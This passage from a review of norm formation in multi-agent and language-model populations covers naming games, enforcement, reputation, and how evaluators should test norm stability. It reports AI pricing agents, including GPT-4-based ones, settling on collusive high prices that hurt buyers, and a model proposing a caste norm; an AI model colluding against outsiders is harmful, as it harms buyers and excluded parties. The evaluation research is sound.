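| 0.55 | 7 | 4 | Defection |
| 0.65 | 4 | 7 | Cooperation |
| 0.8 | 2 | 9 | Cooperation |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10 | Cooperation |

Young proved that when mistakes are rare, a population with two such conventions spends most of its time in the one that takes more mistakes to leave. Game theorists call that convention stochastically stable. Here it is also the risk-dominant one, so the long-run outcome changes from defection to cooperation when δ, the chance of another round, rises past 0.6. This happens even though agents in this model only respond to the record and never try to influence it.

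#### Settling quickly and lasting

A population can settle quickly on a convention that is not stochastically stable. At δ = 0.55, if nine in ten recent opening moves were cooperative, most agents will see enough cooperation to cooperate themselves, and the population will probably soon cooperate almost all the time. No agent can gain by changing alone, and everyone earns three times as much as under mutual defection, but in theory the population will still shift to defection in the long run.

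However, a population can take a very long time to reach the convention that Young's model favours. If one choice in 100 is a mistake, an agent in this cooperative population sees four or more defections in its sample only about once in 500,000 draws, and one agent's response is rarely enough to start a switch. An evaluator could see steady cooperation until the budget ran out. The model's long-run prediction may be correct but have little bearing on a deployment that lasts a few thousand rounds.

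The prediction also depends on mistakes being equally likely under each convention. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that if mistakes can be more common under one convention than another, the theory can predict either one. This matters in practice for language models, which may drift away from one convention more often than from another.

### Language models that agree on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language models could form conventions without a leader or a shared plan. At each step, the software picked two agents at random, and each agent chose one of ten letters as a name. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their own last five interactions. Their prompts described a game with one partner and didn't mention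 a wider population.

Ashery and colleagues ran the game with three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 24 copies of one model at a time. With each model, the population settled on a single name. Three of the four models did so by population round 15, a count adjusted for group size. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups with up to 26 names to choose from.

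The sample prompt stated that the game would last 100 rounds. This known end gives agents no reason to abandon the convention, because matching the other player's name is still the best choice in the last round. In a prisoner's dilemma, a known end could have undermined cooperation through backward induction.

#### How unbiased agents produce a biased group

All ten names would have worked equally well, but the populations chose some much more often than others. In some cases, the individual models were already biased toward certain names. For example, when the list contained the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly chose A from the start.

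A group could also develop a preference that its members didn't show at first. Ashery and colleagues traced this in Llama 3.1 with only two names, Q and M. Agents with no history chose M 50.8 percent of the time, too close to half to indicate a bias. After one interaction, they nearly always kept a name if it had matched and switched if it hadn't, and the two names remained about equally common.

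The difference appeared in the third interaction, by which point some agents had failed twice. After the first mismatch, they had switched to the name their partner used, but their next partner used the name they had just dropped. Agents that had played M and then Q chose M 85 percent of the time, while those that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45 percent. Across the likely histories, 56 percent of choices were now M. M then appeared more often in successful interactions, which reinforced the preference until the whole group used it.

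Testing one agent without a history would therefore have missed the bias. To predict which convention a group will choose, an evaluator needs to test agents with realistic histories or run the whole group several times.

#### How many agents can overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues also tested how well an established name survived. They filled every agent's memory with successful uses of one name, then added a committed minority that always used the other. If the minority was large enough, all the other agents switched to the name it used.

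With Llama 3, a group of 2 percent, or one agent in a population of 48, could overturn the weaker name, but overturning the stronger name with Llama 2 took 67 percent. Laboratory experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25 percent, but these results don't support applying that figure to language models. For three of the models, the group had to succeed within 30 population rounds, so a smaller group might have succeeded with more time.

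Llama 3.1 gave the clearest example of a convention that every agent followed but that was not stable. When the population started in full agreement on the weaker name, it switched to the stronger one without any committed agents. Every agent's memory held only successful uses of the weaker name, but occasional departures from it were enough to start the change. Because a perfect record of coordination was poor evidence that the convention would last, evaluators need to disturb a convention as well as observe it.

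The names were harmless, but the same process could spread a convention that people outside the group care about, such as how AI agents share information or which suppliers they favour. A few committed agents could then strongly influence the others, whether or not their developers intended it.

### Stable prices that harm buyers

A convention can benefit the agents that follow it and harm everyone else. Emilio Calvano and colleagues demonstrated this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) with simple reinforcement-learning programs that set prices in a simulated market. The programs received recent prices as input, could not communicate, and were rewarded only for profit.

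After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs settled on prices well above the competitive level and earned most of the extra profit that a cartel would have made. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price, its rival also cut prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices. The programs had learned something like the limited punishments that sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

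Language models can reach high prices much faster because they don't have to learn the market from scratch. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in 2024 that pricing agents based on GPT-4 charged more than the competitive price in runs of a few hundred rounds. Seemingly harmless changes to the instructions affected how high prices went. Kang notes that results in such experiments also depend on whether agents can communicate. Outside the laboratory, Stephanie Assad and colleagues linked the adoption of pricing algorithms to higher margins in concentrated parts of Germany's petrol market.

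Kang's own promotion game has a similar problem. In its cooperative pattern, the two brands take turns offering a promotion, and each earns an average of 1.5 points a round. If both offered a promotion every round, they would earn nothing, and shoppers would probably pay less. When the planning agents knew the payoffs, they followed the cooperative pattern in every scored round. Kang counts this as successful cooperation, but in an appendix calls strategies that follow this pattern "cartel" strategies.

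Neither experiment includes buyers in its payoffs, and buyers can't punish the sellers. An evaluator who measures only the agents' scores will therefore see a successful and stable agreement. To detect the harm to buyers, the evaluator needs a separate measure, such as a comparison of the prices they pay with those in a competitive market.

### When learning cycles instead of settling

Learning agents may never settle. In matching pennies, if Ann starts to favour heads, Ben can gain by showing tails more often. Ann then does better by switching to tails, Ben responds by switching to heads, and the cycle repeats. The only equilibrium is for both to play heads or tails at random with equal probability. Over many rounds, they may each play heads about half the time without ever approaching that equilibrium, so an evaluator should look at how play changes over time as well as the average.

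Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, studied how exploration affects such cycles. An agent explores when it tries actions that don't currently look best. Their agents used actor–critic reinforcement learning, in which one part of the agent estimates the value of each action and another adjusts how often the agent chooses it. A bonus for choosing actions more randomly made the agents explore.

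For two actions, Geng and colleagues' equation for how an agent's preference changes is

dz/dt = D − ηz.

Here z is the logarithm of how many times more likely the agent is to choose the first action than the second. D is the first action's estimated value minus the second's, and η is the strength of exploration. A positive D makes the agent favour the first action more, and the term −ηz pulls it back towards choosing both actions with equal probability.

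If D stayed at 1 and η were 0.5, z would settle at 2, and the agent would choose the better action about 88 percent of the time. Without exploration, z would keep growing. In a real match, D changes because the other player is learning too. Exploration makes each agent gradually forget its old preferences, which can stop the two agents' strategies from cycling.

Geng and colleagues prove that, without exploration, these agents can't reliably converge to an equilibrium in which everyone randomises among all their actions. They follow a region of nearby starting policies as the agents learn. Learning can stretch or squeeze the region, but a weighted measure of its volume stays the same, so the policies in it can't all converge to a single point.

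They then simulated a two-state version of matching pennies, in which the players' choices affect which state comes next. Without exploration, agents that gave little weight to future rewards had policies that followed regular cycles. As that weight increased, the cycles became less regular and finally chaotic. With enough exploration, the agents converged to an equilibrium instead. Raising the training discount factor to make agents more patient can therefore make their behaviour harder to predict in a game like this, even though patience helps sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

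Exploration also changed the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation kept the environment prosperous. Defection was no longer stable when agents explored an intermediate amount and cared enough about the future, and learning could then lead to cooperation from any starting point. Exploration weakened strong preferences for defection, which helped preserve the environment and made cooperation more valuable. Too much exploration would undo this benefit, because every agent's choices in the equation become closer to random as η grows.

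The effect of exploration depends on the game and on how agents learn, so Geng and colleagues' result need not conflict with Young's model, in which random departures allow a population to leave a convention. Exploration can help agents reach an equilibrium when the only one requires randomising, and it can help a population move between conventions when there are several. Many training methods reduce exploration over time, so a pattern that appears late in training may be stable because the exploration rate has fallen. Evaluators should report that rate along with the stopping rule, and keep it the same when they compare endings.

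## How sanctions, reputation and institutions keep a norm in place

Agents gain nothing by breaking a naming convention, but they can gain by defecting, so cooperation needs a threat of punishment. In a long match, the partner can punish the defector. When agents keep changing partners, the victim may never meet the defector again, so someone else has to punish it.

### When partners change

Suppose a group of agents forms new pairs at random before every round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs. Each agent remembers who has defected against it and defects whenever they meet again. As with a fixed partner, this threat deters defection only if a defector can expect at least one later meeting with the same victim. In a group of N agents, this requires a δ of at least (N−1)/N. The threshold is 0.5 for two agents, as in an ordinary match, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for 100.

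*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) extended the folk theorem to agents that change partners. Cooperation can last because a defection against one agent brings punishment from others. Kandori showed that this can work even when agents know only what has happened to them. An agent whose partner defects starts to defect against everyone, its later partners do the same, and the defection spreads until it reaches the agent that started it. Kandori also showed that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each agent carries a label that changes with its behaviour according to a fixed rule.

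The table compares these kinds of enforcement in a group of four agents.

| How agents respond to a defection | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| The victim defects against that agent whenever they meet | 0.75 |
| The victim defects against everyone, and so does anyone who meets a defection | 0.69 |
| Everyone sees who defected and defects against that agent alone | 0.50 |

In this small group, spreading the defection works only slightly better than direct retaliation, and it harms agents who did nothing wrong. A public record works as well as having a fixed partner.

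One mistaken defection could end cooperation for the whole group if agents have no way to restore it. In 1994, Glenn Ellison constructed strategies that withstand occasional mistakes and showed that sufficiently patient agents can sustain cooperation through community enforcement, whatever the exact payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma.

### What a record has to show

Researchers often study reputation with the donor game. In each round, one agent, the donor, can give up c points to give another agent b points, where b is larger than c. Suppose that donors help only agents with a record of helping, and that they know a recipient's record with probability q. An agent that refuses to help keeps c points but risks losing b points later, so helping is the better choice if qb > c. If b is twice c, donors must know the record more than half the time.

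Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, explain why such a simple record isn't enough. While everyone cooperates, agents who help everybody do as well as agents who check records first, so the agents who help everybody can become common by chance, leaving nobody to refuse defectors. A simple record also makes checking risky, because an agent that refuses to help a defector looks like a defector itself.

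Earlier theoretical work found eight norms that can keep cooperation stable when each agent's reputation is either good or bad. All eight include justified punishment, in which donors must refuse to help agents with a bad reputation, and a donor with a good reputation keeps it after refusing. To apply such a norm, agents need to know whom a partner refused to help, as well as how often. But they may not use this information well, since the models in *CoopEval* cooperated less when they saw more of their partners' history.

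### Who pays to punish

A donor loses nothing by refusing to help, but many sanctions leave the punisher worse off. Axelrod simulated this problem in 1986 with 20 agents that each had repeated chances to defect. A defector gained 3 points, and every other agent lost 1. Any agent that saw the defection could give up 2 points to take 9 from the defector. Each agent had a level of boldness, the highest risk of being seen at which it would still defect, and a level of vengefulness, how often it punished the defections it saw. After every four rounds, the simulation made more copies of the more successful strategies.

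An agent that never punishes avoids losing 2 points each time it sees a defection, and still benefits when others punish. Agents therefore become less vengeful, defecting becomes safe, and the norm collapses. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem, because agents leave the punishing to others.

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm about enforcing norms. Agents could also give up 2 points to take 9 from anyone they saw leave a defection unpunished. A norm of cooperation became established in all five runs of 100 generations each.

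Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, repeated the simulation 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm had almost always formed, as Axelrod reported, but it usually collapsed in the long run.

The norm became vulnerable because it deterred all but the best-hidden defections. When everyone punishes, defecting is worthwhile only if each of the other agents has less than about a 2.4 percent chance of seeing it. Few agents then notice when someone fails to punish a defection. Among the defections that agents do see, the average chance of each other agent seeing them is about 1.6 percent. An agent that lets one pass therefore faces an expected fine of about 2.6 points (18 × 0.016 × 9), which is more than the 2 points it saves. If agents become a little more cautious and defect only when the chance of being seen by each agent is below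 1.9 percent, the expected fine no longer outweighs the saving.

In the simulation, defections often stopped for a while. Vengefulness then had no effect on scores and could drift downwards by chance. When someone defected again, too few agents were still willing to punish.

Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this by changing the payoffs. When they raised the gain from defecting from 3 points to 10, the norm surprisingly held in almost every run, because agents kept trying to defect and others kept punishing them. But the norm quickly collapsed when they weakened the metanorm, under which agents punish those who don't punish defectors, so that this punishment took a tenth as many points from both the punisher and the punished. They thought these values were more realistic. The metanorm also depended on Axelrod's assumption that an agent punishes defectors and non-punishers equally often. Without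 that assumption, agents could follow the norm and leave others to enforce it.

### Institutions as equilibria

According to *Establishing norms with metanorms*, this kind of collapse can motivate the creation of a central authority that enforces the norm in place of individual agents. But the people who run the authority also need a reason to do their job, and someone has to pay them.

One way to deal with this is to treat the institution as part of the game's equilibrium. In 1981, the economist Andrew Schotter described institutions as regular patterns of behaviour that members of a society follow in recurring situations, enforced either by the members themselves or by an outside authority. In 1995, the political scientist Randall Calvert went further and argued that "institution" is just a name for parts of certain equilibria. On this view, a judge's ruling has force because people expect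 others to act on it.

In the group of four agents, a public record can sustain cooperation at δ = 0.6, although neither direct retaliation nor spreading defection can. Suppose each agent pays a record-keeper a small fee every round, and the record lists anyone who doesn't pay as a defector. An agent that refuses to pay and defects gets 5 points now and 1 point in each later round, for an expected total of 6.5. An agent that pays a fee f and cooperates expects a total of (3−f)/0.4, so paying is worthwhile if the fee is no more than 0.4 points. The record-keeper has a reason to stay honest if the agents would stop paying once they found the record unreliable.

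An institution can also change the conditions it depends on, so one that is in equilibrium today can still be making its own survival less likely. Avner Greif and David Laitin, who developed this idea in 2004, contrasted medieval Venice and Genoa. In Genoa, the arrangements that kept peace between rival clans also gave each clan a reason to build up its strength, which made the peace harder to keep. In Venice, the institutions weakened the clans and so became more secure.

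### Agents that learn to enforce a rule

In Axelrod's simulation, agents inherited their willingness to punish. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) instead used reinforcement learning, so the agents had to learn both to follow a rule and to enforce it.

In a study by Köster and colleagues, agents gathered berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison took effect only later, so agents had trouble connecting the harm with the berry. They learned to avoid the berry better when eating it was taboo and other agents punished those who did. When the researchers added a taboo against a harmless berry, the group's returns rose further.

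They argue that this "silly rule" helps because it gives agents more practice at enforcement, since agents have to learn how to punish as well as whom to punish. This fits what happened to Axelrod's metanorm, which weakened when agents had few violations to punish. But the experimenters chose both taboos, so the experiment doesn't show how a group comes to have one rule instead of another.

#### Learning from public sanctions

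In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let agents develop their own rules. In one of their two environments, agents could replant berry patches in red, green or blue. Each colour grew faster as its share of the berries rose, so everyone benefited if the group agreed on one. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and half got twice as much from green. Planting took time away from eating, so each agent gained by leaving it to others.

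Agents could punish one another by firing a beam. The first hit froze an agent for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards took 10 points from it and removed it for another 25 steps. An agent's colour showed what it had last planted, and grey usually meant that it had been eating without planting.

Every agent had access to all the sanctions in the group and used them to train a classifier that predicted which behaviour the others would punish. The agent received extra reward for punishing behaviour that its classifier predicted the group would punish, and a penalty for punishing anything else.

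Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier were more likely to concentrate on one colour than groups of ordinary learners. They also earned more, even after counting the harm from punishment. They didn't punish less overall, so the improvement must have come from how they used punishment.

Some groups settled on blue. When agents happened to plant blue early on and punish those who didn't plant, the classifiers learned to label blue planting as approved, which reinforced the pattern. These groups mostly stayed with blue through later training, although every agent would have preferred red or green.

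Vinitsky and colleagues avoided the second-order free-rider problem by rewarding agents directly for punishing in line with the group. Their experiment therefore shows how a group can settle on what to punish, but not that self-interested agents would punish others if doing so left them worse off.

Success could also undermine the norm, as it did in Axelrod's simulation. In most experiments, Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they let the training continue in their second environment, where agents had to agree on which pollution to clean up, the group's returns rose early and then fell. They couldn't confirm the cause, but the classifiers may have lost the ability to recognise punishable behaviour because agents had suppressed it and no longer saw it. They also found that agents that learned only from sanctions they saw themselves did better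 than ordinary learners but worse than agents that learned from all sanctions.

People may learn how to punish in a similar way. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* reports that informal rules about punishment vary substantially between societies, which suggests that people can learn them.

### Norms that include expectations

Vinitsky and colleagues' agents learned what others would punish. In *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, Puelma Touzel (2026) makes expectations part of the definition of a norm. Each norm prescribes what an agent should do when it sees a signal and describes what the other agent will do when it sees its own signal. An agent has reason to adopt the norm only if the prescribed action is a best reply to the described behaviour. Puelma Touzel takes this theory from a 2019 paper by Bryce Morsky and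 Erol Akçay, restates it in terms of reinforcement learning, and analyses how norms compete in a population.

The main example is a game of chicken, in which two cars approach a crossing. Suppose each driver gets 3 points if both stop and nothing if both go. If only one goes, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. A traffic light shows red to both drivers a quarter of the time, and otherwise shows red to one and green to the other.

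| What all drivers do | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Stop on red and go on green | 2.6 |
| Go on red and stop on green | 1.9 |
| Ignore the light and stop half the time | 2.0 |

The first two norms are both stable, because a driver who breaks either one alone does worse. Yet drivers who all go on red and stop on green do worse than they would if everyone ignored the light. They can't leave this norm one at a time, because a driver who starts to obey the light will keep meeting others who do the opposite.

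Puelma Touzel simulated populations in which norms with above-average payoffs became more common. In some settings, nearly every starting mix of norms led to drivers obeying the light. When the light showed red to both drivers less often, many starting mixes led to the opposite norm.

Unlike the berry experiments, this analysis provides a way to calculate from the payoffs and signals which norms can last. However, it has no learning agents like those of Köster or Vinitsky, and nobody in it punishes anyone. Its norms hold only because each driver expects the others to follow them, so we can't tell from it how sanctions would change the result.

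### The donor game across generations of language models

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether language models could develop norms of reputation on their own. Twelve copies of one model started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds of the donor game, in which a donor chooses how much to give and the recipient gets twice that amount. Each donor saw how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor and to whom, what that agent had given before, and so on for up to three steps. This let donors distinguish a selfish agent from one that had refused to help a selfish agent.

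Each agent wrote a strategy before play began. The six agents with the most units then moved on to the next generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations. The agents did not know how many rounds they would play.

The experiment was meant to rule out direct retaliation by never pairing the same two agents twice. But some pairs must have met more than once, because each agent had only 11 possible partners for 12 rounds. If agents also alternated between giving and receiving, as described in the prompt, each could meet only the six agents on the opposite schedule. Some direct retaliation may therefore have been possible.

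#### Differences between the models

In the version presented at the AAMAS conference in 2025, Vallinder and Hughes report five runs for each of three models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations tended to become more cooperative over the generations, GPT-4o populations became less so, and Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no clear trend. The axes on the charts of average final resources extend to 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o.

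These differences look larger than the differences in generosity behind them, because gifts double in value and recipients can pass them on. The table shows what agents would have on average after 12 rounds if all of them always gave away the same share.

| Share given away | Average final resources |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 25% | 53 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 75% | About 3,480 |
| Everything | 30,720 |

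Raising the share that agents give from half to three-quarters multiplies their final resources by almost nine. An evaluator comparing norms should therefore look at the share given as well as the final resources.

In the best run for each model, the average share given rose by 4.35 percent per generation for Claude and 1.23 percent for Gemini, and fell by 1.65 percent for GPT-4o. Selection favoured more generous agents in six generations of the Claude run but in only two of the GPT-4o run. This suggests the Claude agents had developed a norm that rewarded generosity. Their written strategies included increasingly detailed ways to punish agents who gave little.

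Vallinder and Hughes then let agents give up some of their own resources to punish one another. Claude populations achieved even higher scores with this option, but the other two models did not. Adding a way to punish therefore doesn't guarantee a better norm, because agents also have to punish the right targets.

#### Differences between runs of the same model

The five Claude runs differed substantially from one another, as did the five Gemini runs, although the instructions were the same. Only GPT-4o's decline was consistent across its runs. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that the outcome of a run depends heavily on the strategies agents happen to write at the start. Later agents learn from the survivors, so an early difference can persist through a whole run. The ten generations of a run are therefore not independent tests, and each model's result rests on five observations.

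All three models date from 2024, so the ranking is weak evidence about current models. The variation between runs is a more lasting reason for caution, because a single run could have made Claude or Gemini look much more or much less cooperative than it usually was.

### Two rival norms for two chairs

A group can use every opportunity it has and still divide the benefits very unequally. *MAD Chairs* (Santos-Lang and Homan, 2025) studies this with a game in which each player picks a chair and wins only if no one else picks it. With three players and two chairs, at most one player can win each round.

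Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla play many rounds. Under a turn-taking norm, each wins every third round. Under a caste norm, Ann always sits alone while Ben and Carla share the other chair, so Ann wins every round. Both norms produce one win per round, so an evaluator who looks only at the group's average score can't tell them apart.

Santos-Lang and Homan see the same problem wherever people compete for too few places, such as hospital beds or space on a shop's shelves. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a related risk in social welfare, where interacting AI agents could produce implicit social scoring.

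#### The argument for turn-taking

Both norms use a record of "debt", which grows when a player wins at others' expense. Turn-taking reserves chairs for the players with the least debt, and caste reserves them for the players with the most. Santos-Lang and Homan argue that players who follow caste will all switch to turn-taking:

1. In any mix of the two norms with unequal results, no player does worse than the lowest-ranked caste player.
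2. That player therefore wins less often than average.
3. If everyone took turns, every player would win equally often, so this player would do better.
4. The player therefore switches, and the same reasoning applies to the next caste player until none remain.

The proof contains a small error. It gives the average chance of winning as chairs divided by players, which is 2/3 here. But only one of the three players can win each round, so the correct figure is 1/3. The lowest-ranked player's chance under caste is still lower than this.

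Step 4 is the main weakness, because it compares nobody switching with everybody switching. If Carla alone moves to Ann's chair, she and Ann both lose and Ben wins, so Carla gains nothing. Santos-Lang and Homan accept that a player losing under caste gains nothing immediately by switching alone, but their proof assumes that the others will follow her. Ann has no reason to, since she would go from winning every round to winning one in three.

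Whenever two players share a chair and the third sits alone, no player can win more by being the only one to move. Any fixed schedule of winners is therefore an equilibrium, fair or not. This is true at every δ, even when players know which round is last, so changing the stopping rule would not rule out caste.

Carla does have some power, because she can stop Ann from winning without losing anything herself. She could do this every round until Ann agreed to take turns. Ben would win in the meantime, though, so he would have little reason to support a fairer arrangement.

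#### Adding up the wins

The proof also compares "total future outcomes over indefinite rounds". In an endless game, winning every second round and winning every third round both add up to infinitely many wins, so the outcomes have to be averaged or discounted before they can be compared. Under turn-taking, each player's average is 1/3, but discounting makes each player's result depend on who goes first.

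| | Ann (first) | Ben (second) | Carla (third) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking, δ = 0.9 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Turn-taking, δ = 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Caste, δ = 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Caste, δ = 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Carla prefers turn-taking in both cases, but turn-taking gives players almost equal expected wins only when the match is likely to last. At δ = 0.5, Ann can expect four times as many wins as Carla just because she goes first. An evaluator could reduce this difference by drawing the order at random.

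#### A third strategy

Santos-Lang and Homan acknowledge that their proof covers only turn-taking and caste. They also describe a strategy in which some players work together to exclude another. If Ann and Ben always choose different chairs, Carla has to share with one of them and the other wins, so Carla can never win. Ann and Ben can each win half the time, compared with a third of the time under turn-taking.

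Ann and Ben's agreement to exclude Carla may not last, because Carla can choose which of them wins. If she always blocks Ann, Ann gets nothing from the agreement and might join Carla in excluding Ben. Turn-taking becomes more attractive if players can sit out a round. If one player sits out each round in turn, the other two both win, so each player wins two-thirds of the time. This is better than the half that Ann and Ben get by excluding Carla, but it works only if the player who sits out can trust the others to do the same later.

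Santos-Lang and Homan also asked five language models to recommend moves for five players and four chairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed a caste norm, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking proposed a fixed rotation. The moves that GPT-4o mini and QwQ-32B-Preview recommended didn't produce as many winners as possible. DeepSeek-V3 proposed a norm but couldn't justify it convincingly. Santos-Lang and Homan judged that all five had failed, which seems harsh on Gemini. They object that players could exploit a fixed rotation by leaving and rejoining at the right time, but their proof doesn't cover players who leave and rejoin. If the group's membership is fixed, a full rotation gives everyone the same number of wins.

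## Deciding how long to run and testing whether a norm is stable

A match can stop at random, but the evaluator still has to decide when to end the whole run. If the run is too short, the agents may not have settled on a pattern, or they may have settled on one that would have collapsed later, as Axelrod's metanorm did when Galan and Izquierdo ran the simulation for longer. Extra rounds reduce these risks but don't remove them, so the evaluator also needs to disturb the pattern and see whether the agents return to it.

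### A plan to fix before the run

1. **Define the norm as something to count.** For example, a group might have a norm of cooperation if its agents cooperate in at least 90 percent of rounds and at least half of all defections bring a defection in return. High cooperation alone would show only a regularity. Writing the definition first also keeps the evaluator from searching the log afterwards for any pattern that looks stable.

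2. **Set the length in advance.** Pilot runs show roughly how long play takes to settle. The main runs can then last several times as long, and the pilots should stay out of the results. Matches can still have random lengths if the evaluator draws them beforehand.

3. **Repeat the run from several seeds.** Each run gives only one observation of which norm forms, and Claude populations in the donor game differed greatly under identical instructions.

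4. **Save the state and disturb copies of it.** With software agents, the evaluator can copy every agent's memory and parameters at one moment, apply a different disturbance to each copy, and leave one copy alone for comparison.

5. **Score the final rounds separately.** An average over the whole run includes the early rounds, when the agents were still learning. The evaluator can compare the last tenth of the run with the tenth before it. If cooperation drops, a saved copy that runs for longer can help explain why. A drop at the same round as before suggests that play was changing anyway, while a drop that moves to the new end suggests that the agents saw the ending coming.

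### Why stopping at a calm moment biases the result

Stopping an evaluation as soon as play looks settled saves money on further rounds, but it can make a norm appear to exist where there is none.

Suppose an agent cooperates at random 80 percent of the time, whatever anyone else does, and the evaluator stops after ten cooperative rounds in a row. Such a streak takes about 42 rounds to appear on average. The evaluator then reports perfect cooperation over the last ten rounds, even though the agent would probably have defected about twice in the next ten.

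Every run that stops under this rule ends with a streak, so its final rounds always score 100 percent. This happens even when a population alternates between cooperation and defection, because the evaluator stops during a cooperative phase. The bias is worse if only cooperation counts as settled, because runs that have settled on defection then continue until they change or the money runs out.

An evaluator who can't choose a length in advance can use the streak to decide when scoring begins. After the streak, the run continues for a fixed number of rounds, say 200, and only those rounds count. The random agent would then score about 80 percent. Runs that never produce a streak belong in the results too, labeled as not having settled.

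### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a group follows its norm for 300 rounds without a breach. If each round has the same chance p of a breach, independently of the others, the chance of 300 clean rounds is (1−p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest breach rate that is still compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

The agents could therefore still break the norm about once every 100 rounds. At that rate, a deployment of 10,000 rounds would have about 100 breaches, and if the agents use grim trigger, a single breach is enough to end cooperation. The upper limit on the breach rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean rounds, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean rounds.

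Both assumptions are doubtful for learning agents, because the rounds of a match depend on one another and the breach rate may change. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) studied how well language agents keep track of a changing situation during long tasks. In some settings, one more step made almost no difference, but near a critical point it caused a sudden collapse. If something similar happens to norms, a calm stretch is weak evidence about a much longer run.

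The same calculation works for whole runs. Suppose 20 independent runs all reach the same norm. If a share q of all possible runs would reach it, the chance of this result is q²⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives q ≈ 0.86, so the evaluator can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that at least about 86 percent of runs would reach the norm.

| Independent runs, all reaching the same norm | Lowest share of all runs, at 95% confidence |
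|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

These limits apply only to the exact setup the evaluator repeated. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs for each condition. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate was 98.2 percent with a plain description of a strategic personality and 23.0 percent with a more descriptive version of the same personality. The largest difference between formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7 for DeepSeek V3.2.

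Interaction between the copies increased the effect for three of the four models. The same change in format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points when it played a copy of itself, but by an average of 27 points when it played fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. Thirty runs with only the plain description would have made cooperation look almost certain, so an evaluator with a budget for 30 runs may learn more from six wordings with five seeds each than from one wording with 30 seeds.

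### Six ways to disturb a norm

A norm that no agent has breached may be robust or merely untested. The table lists six disturbances and what the agents' response to each can reveal.

| Disturbance | If the pattern survives | If the pattern breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Replace members one at a time | Newcomers can learn it, so it can outlive its founders | It depended on particular agents, or newcomers could not work it out |
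| Force one defection | The agents can recover from a breach | One mistake can end cooperation |
| Add a committed minority | The others can resist a group of that size | A group of that size can overturn it |
| Change the payoffs | The incentive is still strong enough, or the agents act from habit | The agents respond to the incentive |
| Remove the punisher | Other agents take over, or nobody tries to defect | It depended on one agent's enforcement |
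| Announce an end | The agents have a reason to comply that doesn't depend on later rounds, or they ignored the announcement | The prospect of later rounds probably sustained it |

Forcing a defection is the most direct test of whether a regular pattern of behavior is also a norm. The software changes one agent's move to a defection, and the evaluator records who responds, how harshly, and how many rounds pass before cooperation returns. If nobody responds, the agents may still cooperate for the rest of the run, but there is no sign that they enforce cooperation.

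Evaluators should increase the size of a **committed minority** in steps, because the size needed to overturn a convention can vary widely, as it did in Ashery and colleagues' naming game.

**A change in payoffs** works best when theory predicts a different outcome under the new payoffs. In the usual game, for example, raising the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 2 points raises the lowest δ at which cooperation is an equilibrium from 0.5 to 2/3. Cooperation is therefore no longer an equilibrium at δ = 0.6. Agents that keep cooperating long after the change are probably acting from habit or concern for one another.

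Removing the punisher may have no visible effect at first, because agents that have learned not to defect won't immediately discover that defection now goes unpunished. The evaluator can speed up this discovery by forcing a defection after the punisher is gone.

An evaluator who announces when a match will end should tell all agents in the same public message, and must then end the match as announced. A naming convention should survive the announcement, while cooperation that depends on later punishment should weaken.

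One recovery could be luck, so each disturbance needs several runs. Comparing each disturbed copy with the undisturbed one shows whether the pattern would have changed anyway.

### Can newcomers learn the norm?

Replacing members tests a norm fairly only if the new agents can learn it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by placing a newcomer in a simulated café, library or other public place with a hidden rule. The 50 rules were arbitrary so that models could not rely on familiar manners. One allowed agents to move only on even-numbered turns, and another required everyone to leave by the left door. Agents could physically break the rules, but a red X then marked those who did for everyone to see.

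The newcomer had 200 steps to observe and act, and updated a written guess about the rule as it went. Li and colleagues then froze the guess and tested the newcomer in new situations. It succeeded if it finished its task without breaking the rule.

| Newcomer | Success in the familiar layout |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
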